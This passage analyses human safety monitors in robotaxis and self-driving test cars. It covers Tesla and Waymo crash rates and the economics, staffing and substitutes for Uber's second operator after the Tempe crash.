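Waymo reports crashes to NHTSA under the same order as Tesla, but the two companies' crash rates are only roughly comparable. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* (2025) gave one crash every 98,600 miles for Waymo, with nobody supervising in the car, and one every 62,500 miles for Tesla. The Tesla figure implies four crashes in 250,000 miles, but the reports now show seven crashes by the end of September. If the Waymo figure goes back before June 2025, it includes minor crashes that the current order excludes.

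Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and roughly 50 reported incidents there by February 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), but those numbers don't give an incident rate per mile.

Even a precise comparison would measure Waymo's software against Tesla's software and monitor combined. If Waymo's cars crash less often, its software may be better, and Tesla's cars might have crashed far more often without a monitor.

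Putting the monitor in the driver's seat doesn't prevent all crashes either. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the agency identified 16 crashes of cars run by Avride, another developer testing in Texas, all with a monitor in that seat. In some, the cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them, although the monitor had a wheel and pedals.

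### Crashes that never happened

Crash reports don't include the crashes that monitors prevent. The monitor who stopped the car for the delivery truck that was parking may have prevented a crash, but the only public record of the incident is the rider's video. ArenaEV noted in 2025 that Tesla had released no data on how often monitors stepped in.

Suppose the software makes H errors that would each cause a crash, and monitors catch a fraction p of them. The number of reported crashes is then:

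H × (1 − p)

The six collisions with objects could mean that the software made six such errors and the monitors caught none, or that it made 600 and the monitors caught 99 percent. The crash reports would be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the monitors were useless or essential.

### What happened when the monitors left

In principle, comparing crash rates before and after removing the monitors should give p. If nothing else changed, the rate would rise from H × (1 − p) to H for the same distance.

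Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September 2026, according to a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Motorhead counted 24 crashes, or one every 83,000 miles (interval 56,000 to 130,000). Based on the estimate of 800,000 miles for the earlier period, the driverless crash rate is 0.64 times the rate with monitors. The interval for that ratio is about 0.3 to 1.3, so there may have been no real change.

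Taken literally, a lower crash rate without monitors would make p negative, meaning that monitors caused crashes. The difference more likely comes from how miles were counted. The earlier total covers only paid miles, while the driverless total probably includes miles driven empty. If the cars with monitors drove one empty mile for every two paid ones, they covered 1.2 million miles and crashed once every 80,000 miles, almost the same rate as the driverless cars.

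Much else changed in those months:

- Tesla updated its software and enlarged its Austin service area.
- It launched driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The website Live in the Future quotes Reuters as reporting that some new service areas were in less-trafficked neighbourhoods outside city centres.
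- In September it added Cybercabs. By mid-November they had been in eight reported crashes, half of them with human supervision, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

Removing the monitor may also change which incidents Tesla learns about. An employee in the car will notice a scraped wheel and can report it, but with an empty car Tesla depends on sensors or a later inspection. Injuries are a poor measure too, because an empty car has nobody in it to be hurt.

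Motorhead points out that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But according to the Chinese report, driverless miles also grew about eightfold over the quarter. If that refers to the running total, the cars had covered about 250,000 miles by the end of June, with six crashes, and drove another 1.75 million by the end of September, with 18 more. The rate would then have improved from about one crash every 42,000 miles to one every 97,000, although with so few crashes that could be luck.

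Fault also matters. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two driverless crashes between mid-June and mid-July. In both, another driver hit a stationary Tesla, so a monitor could hardly have prevented either crash.

A better comparison would use the months when Tesla ran cars with and without monitors in Austin at the same time. According to Fortune (2026), Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla was offering "randomly selected paid rides" without a monitor. If Tesla chose those rides at random, the two groups would have had similar software, streets and traffic. But Tesla hasn't published separate mileage for each group, and employees in other cars followed some of the cars without monitors.

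If cars with monitors crash once every 80,000 miles, the comparison would also need about two million miles of driving in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the crash rate. Tesla could learn more quickly by reviewing its records of each time a monitor stopped a car and simulating what would have happened otherwise.

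## What does a second person cost, and can anything replace them?

Putting a second person in every test car would probably have cost Uber between 2 and 7.5 percent of its 2017 self-driving spending. The lost mileage could have mattered more, because each second person could otherwise have operated another car. Attention cameras, video review and limits on time at the wheel can each replace part of what a second person does. But none of them can alert the operator to a pedestrian the operator has missed, and there is little evidence on how well these measures work for people who supervise automation.

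### How many cars could Tempe's operators run?

Suppose N operators each spend h hours a week in the cars, with c people in each car. The number of car-hours they can run is:

N × h / c

Tempe had 254 operators on 40-hour weeks, enough to run 10,160 car-hours a week working alone or 5,080 in pairs. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the cars would cover about 100,000 fewer miles a week with paired operators. A company that is short of operators therefore loses mileage by putting a second person in each car, in addition to paying that person's wages.

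But the number of cars also limits how many operators can work at once. The ten shift teams listed by the NTSB covered 154.5 hours a week, from about five in the morning until two or three the next morning. Tempe's 40 cars could run for at most 6,180 car-hours a week on that schedule, so by March 2018 the site had more operators than one-person crews could use. The next table assumes that each team had about 25 people.

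| Teams on shift at once | Hours a week | Operators on shift | Cars running with one person each | Cars running with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| Two | 51 | 51 | 40 | 25 |
| Three | 62 | 76 | 40 | 38 |
| Four | 31.5 | 102 | 40 | 40 |

On these figures, one-person crews could run about 6,030 car-hours a week and two-person crews about 5,010, only 17 percent fewer. That assumes everyone spent the whole shift in a car. If half of the operators on shift were on a break, in a briefing or off sick, two-person crews would run 47 percent fewer car-hours than one-person crews.

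Operators seem to have spent much of their time out of the cars. Vasquez had driven for only 234 hours in total, manual and autonomous combined. Even if she drove all of those hours after moving to solo work in October, they made up 28 percent of her paid hours since then. The fleet's mileage suggests something similar. According to Wired, Uber boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week in late 2017. At 20 miles an hour, that is 4,200 car-hours, or about ten hours a week for each of the roughly 400 operators it had by March.

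It isn't clear what the operators were doing the rest of the time. If they were waiting for a free car, Uber could have put many of them in passenger seats at almost no extra cost. If briefings, inspections and breaks filled the day, pairing them would have cut mileage nearly in half.

### What does the second seat cost in wages?

Uber's operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour plus full benefits, according to Wired. Taggers came from the same pool of staff, so they presumably earned the same. Google offered $20 an hour in Arizona for six to eight hours of testing a day, according to Engadget's *Google is hiring autonomous car testers in Arizona* (2016).

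Recent job advertisements offer somewhat more:

- In Phoenix, Transdev's *L2* listing, updated in June 2026, offers $23 to $26 an hour. Transdev is a transport contractor that supplies operators to Waymo, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Sees Human Drivers in Autonomous Cars for Foreseeable Future*.
- In San Francisco, pay started at $29 in Transdev's *Self Driving Vehicle Operator* (2025), an advertisement for work on Waymo's cars. Another Transdev listing there gives $29 to $35 and says operators may work alone or with a co-driver.
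- Avride offers $25 in Austin.
- Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* listing for San Francisco gives $25.25 to $34, with 10 to 15 percent more for afternoon and night shifts.

Employers also pay for benefits. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists $16.40 an hour in benefits and other costs on top of a truck driver's wage of $28.74, an extra 57 percent. If the same ratio applied at Uber, an operator paid $22 an hour would have cost about $34.55 an hour.

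At that rate, a second person for the 4,200 car-hours a week that Uber was driving would have cost $7.5 million a year. If Uber had needed to hire 400 more people full time, the cost would have been about $29 million. Carrier Management puts Uber's research spending at $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, so the wages would have been between 2 and 7.5 percent of the 2017 figure. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) explains that the totals include flying cars and other projects, so the wages would have been a somewhat higher share of self-driving spending alone.

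Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor in its decision, though some employees had heard that it wanted to spread labour costs over more miles. The amounts involved make Uber's denial fairly believable about payroll. But Uber may still have wanted more miles from the same staff, which is close to the reason it gave the NTSB after the crash.

### When would a second person pay for themselves?

Here is an illustration with round numbers. Suppose the second person costs $30 an hour and preventing one death is worth $13 million. The wages are worth paying on deaths alone if the second person prevents at least one death in every:

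$13,000,000 / $30 per hour ≈ 433,000 car-hours

At 20 miles an hour, that is about 8.7 million miles. The speed is reasonable for Tempe, since the NTSB's figures for Vasquez's 73 laps give an average of about 19 miles an hour.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the value that officials use to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the deaths it would prevent. That value was $10.5 million for 2018 and is $14.2 million for 2025, the latest year listed. The hourly costs below are the midpoint of each pay range plus 57 percent.

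| | Cost per hour | Value of preventing a death | Car-hours per death prevented | Miles at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $30.00 | $13.0 million | 433,000 | 8.7 million |
| Uber, 2018 | $34.55 | $10.5 million | 304,000 | 6.1 million |
| Transdev, Phoenix, 2026 | $38.48 | $14.2 million | 369,000 | 7.4 million |
| Transdev, San Francisco | $50.26 | $14.2 million | 283,000 | 5.7 million |

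If Uber's cars kept up 84,000 miles a week, they drove about 1.7 million miles in the 20 weeks before the Tempe crash, mostly with lone operators. If the true rate was one death per 1.7 million miles, a second person would have needed to prevent only 28 percent of such deaths to justify the cost. But a single death is compatible with a true rate as low as one per 67 million miles. At that rate, preventing every death would not by itself have justified the cost.

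The case for a second person is stronger when it includes injuries, and the department's guidance also covers the value of preventing them. If a serious injury counts for a tenth as much as a death, and the second person prevents ten serious injuries for each death prevented, the benefit doubles. Preventing one death every 12 million miles would then have been enough to justify the second person at Uber's 2018 costs.

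Preventing minor damage would add much less to the savings. Robbie Miller, the manager who warned Uber before the crash, complained that operators were damaging cars nearly every other day in February 2018. A second person across the whole fleet would have cost about $145,000 a week. Preventing damage would have covered that only if the second person had stopped every one of those incidents, saving an average of about $41,000 each time. That is a lot for minor damage, even to a car with expensive sensors.

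Stopping the programme could have cost much more. Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months after the crash. It closed its Tempe site and, according to Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018), laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh. It also settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

At the 2018 rate, Uber's research division spent about $345 million during those nine months. Engineers could keep working on the software without road tests, so the share wasted by the halt is a guess. If it was only a tenth, the loss was about $35 million, more than three times the official value of a life. Adding that loss to the value of preventing the death raises the break-even distance to 26 million miles. Even a company that cared only about its own money would have had good reason to consider a second person.

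Managers may still have undervalued this protection, because they saw the extra miles from one-person crews in every weekly total but would have had no record of what an avoided crash had saved.

### Attention cameras

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars had a camera system made by Nauto. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching.

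The delay before the chime matters a great deal. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before she hit Herzberg. With a three-second delay, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before impact. A colleague's shout at that point would only have slowed the car to about 23 miles an hour by the time it hit Herzberg. With a two-second delay, Vasquez would probably have had just enough time to stop. However, a shorter delay would produce more false alarms, because operators have to look away from the road ahead to check side streets and mirrors.

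The chime would probably have helped more by interrupting her earlier in the trip, since she had taken many long looks away. It is hard to watch a television show while the car keeps chiming, especially if each chime also notifies a supervisor.

An attention camera can't do much when an operator's mind wanders. People in the circuit-board experiment apparently looked at defects without noticing them, and an operator can do the same with a pedestrian while the camera records the operator as attentive. Uber's cameras also covered only the driver's seat, so they gave no warning when the second crew member stopped watching the road.

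The closest evidence on professional drivers comes from ordinary commercial vehicles. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) compared warning lights in the cab with coaching by supervisors who used video of the driver. The study covered 315 vehicles at two companies, in local trucking and oil and gas support, over about two years. NIOSH, the US workplace safety research agency, concludes that in-vehicle monitoring systems can reduce risky driving when employers pair them with video-based coaching.

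This suggests that the supervisor's follow-up is important in a system like Uber's. But the truck drivers were driving, and such systems record events such as hard braking. In a test car, the software brakes, and the operator's main failing is to do nothing. No published study seems to have measured how much an attention camera improves monitoring by professional test-car operators.

### Video review by supervisors

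Supervisors can also review recordings without any live alert. This can't stop a crash that is about to happen, but it can deter phone use if operators expect someone to check. In the laboratory, pairs stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback.

Uber had the recordings but rarely used them. One supervisor told Wired that the company didn't watch operators live because it didn't want them to feel spied on. Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's operators in Tempe, said that regular checks and ride-alongs seemed to become less frequent as mileage grew.

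Reviewing a random ten minutes of video a week for each of Tempe's 254 operators would have taken only about 42 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job. If an operator watched a phone throughout one shift in five and the reviewer sampled one shift a week, the chance of catching that operator would be 20 percent in the first week and 89 percent within ten weeks. Vasquez had worked alone for about 20 weeks before the crash.

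Footage can also reveal lapses that operators don't know about and so can't report. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which was more dangerous and which he didn't remember.

Uber fired Caplinger. It also fired Flavio Beltran for photographing an aircraft's vapour trail from the driver's seat. Beltran had designed the posters telling operators not to use their phones. Both men told Wired that they wouldn't have taken the pictures with a colleague in the car. They had an obvious reason to blame the company's staffing, but their accounts are among the few direct reports of what a second person might have prevented.

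Prompt feedback seems to help. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) describes a Virginia Tech study that used video and sensor data from commercial vehicles. Coaching worked better when truck drivers received it within a week of the incident.

### Limits on time at the wheel

From December 2018, Uber limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required a break after at most two. Before the crash, it had allowed ten hours of driving.

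Breaks restore attention in the laboratory, but most of the decline there comes long before two hours are up. The two-hour limit would not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened 39 minutes after Vasquez reached a public road, or the Mountain View incident, in which Waymo's driver apparently fell asleep after about an hour. There is little evidence from working operators, though the Swedish shuttle study also suggested that time since the last break matters most.

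Because of the limit on time at the wheel, operators can work in pairs without reducing their total mileage. Suppose two operators work eight-hour shifts and neither may spend more than four hours at the wheel. If they work alone, each runs a car for four hours, which gives eight car-hours. If they share a car and swap seats halfway through, they also get eight car-hours, but they need only one car instead of two.

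The second person still costs something, because a lone operator could spend the rest of the shift on other useful work, such as reviewing footage. But a company that takes a four-hour limit seriously has already given up most of the mileage it could gain by using lone operators.

Some current jobs would exceed Uber's limit. Transdev's Phoenix operators drive for six to eight hours a day and work "mostly individually". Tesla's June 2026 listing for an *AI Safety Operator* in Chicago lists the same hours. The Tesla operator also records data, fixes minor equipment faults and writes detailed daily reports, though not necessarily while the car is moving.

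### Logging after the drive

Annotating events from the car's records after a drive lets the operator keep watching the road. But somebody still has to do the work, and the amount depends on how often the operator has to take over. If each takeover takes two minutes to annotate and the car averages 20 miles an hour, a takeover every 0.8 miles, which was Uber's rate in March 2017, creates 50 minutes of work for every hour on the road. That is nearly as much labor as employing a tagger. A takeover every 13 miles creates about three minutes of work per hour.

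The car's records also don't reliably show what the system failed to detect. According to Wired, Uber's operators were supposed to call out cyclists, pedestrians and signs while a second person, the tagger, checked on a laptop that the system had registered each one. An engineer could do the same check later by comparing video with the system's records, but that takes much longer than annotating takeovers.

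Calling out objects may also have helped the operator, because it is hard to name every cyclist without looking for them. Moving the logging to the office removes this possible benefit along with the distraction. The practice may have varied, since the NTSB says the person in the passenger seat called out road signs.

### Why Uber's later results can't separate the colleague from the camera

Uber introduced the camera and brought back the second person at the same time. Let a be the reduction in lapses from adding a colleague alone, b the reduction from adding a camera alone, and k any extra effect of having both. The total reduction is:

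a + b + k + the effect of everything else that changed

Even if Uber had published perfect figures for attention before and after the crash, they would show only this total. k could be positive if the colleague reinforces the chime, or negative if the colleague stops watching the operator because the camera does.

To separate the effect of a second person from that of a camera monitoring the operator, Uber would have needed to run four groups of comparable cars: one with neither safeguard, one with only the second person, one with only the camera, and one with both. The cars without the camera safeguard would still have needed to record the operator's gaze, but without sounding the chime or sending reports to supervisors.

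Whether a car already has a camera can affect whether a second person is worth the money. Suppose cars with neither safeguard would kill one person every two million miles, and each safeguard prevents half of the deaths that would otherwise occur. Without the camera, a second person prevents one death every four million miles. That is enough to justify the wages, since the break-even point in 2018 was one death prevented every 6.1 million miles. With the camera, a second person prevents one death every eight million miles, which is too few to justify the wages on deaths alone.
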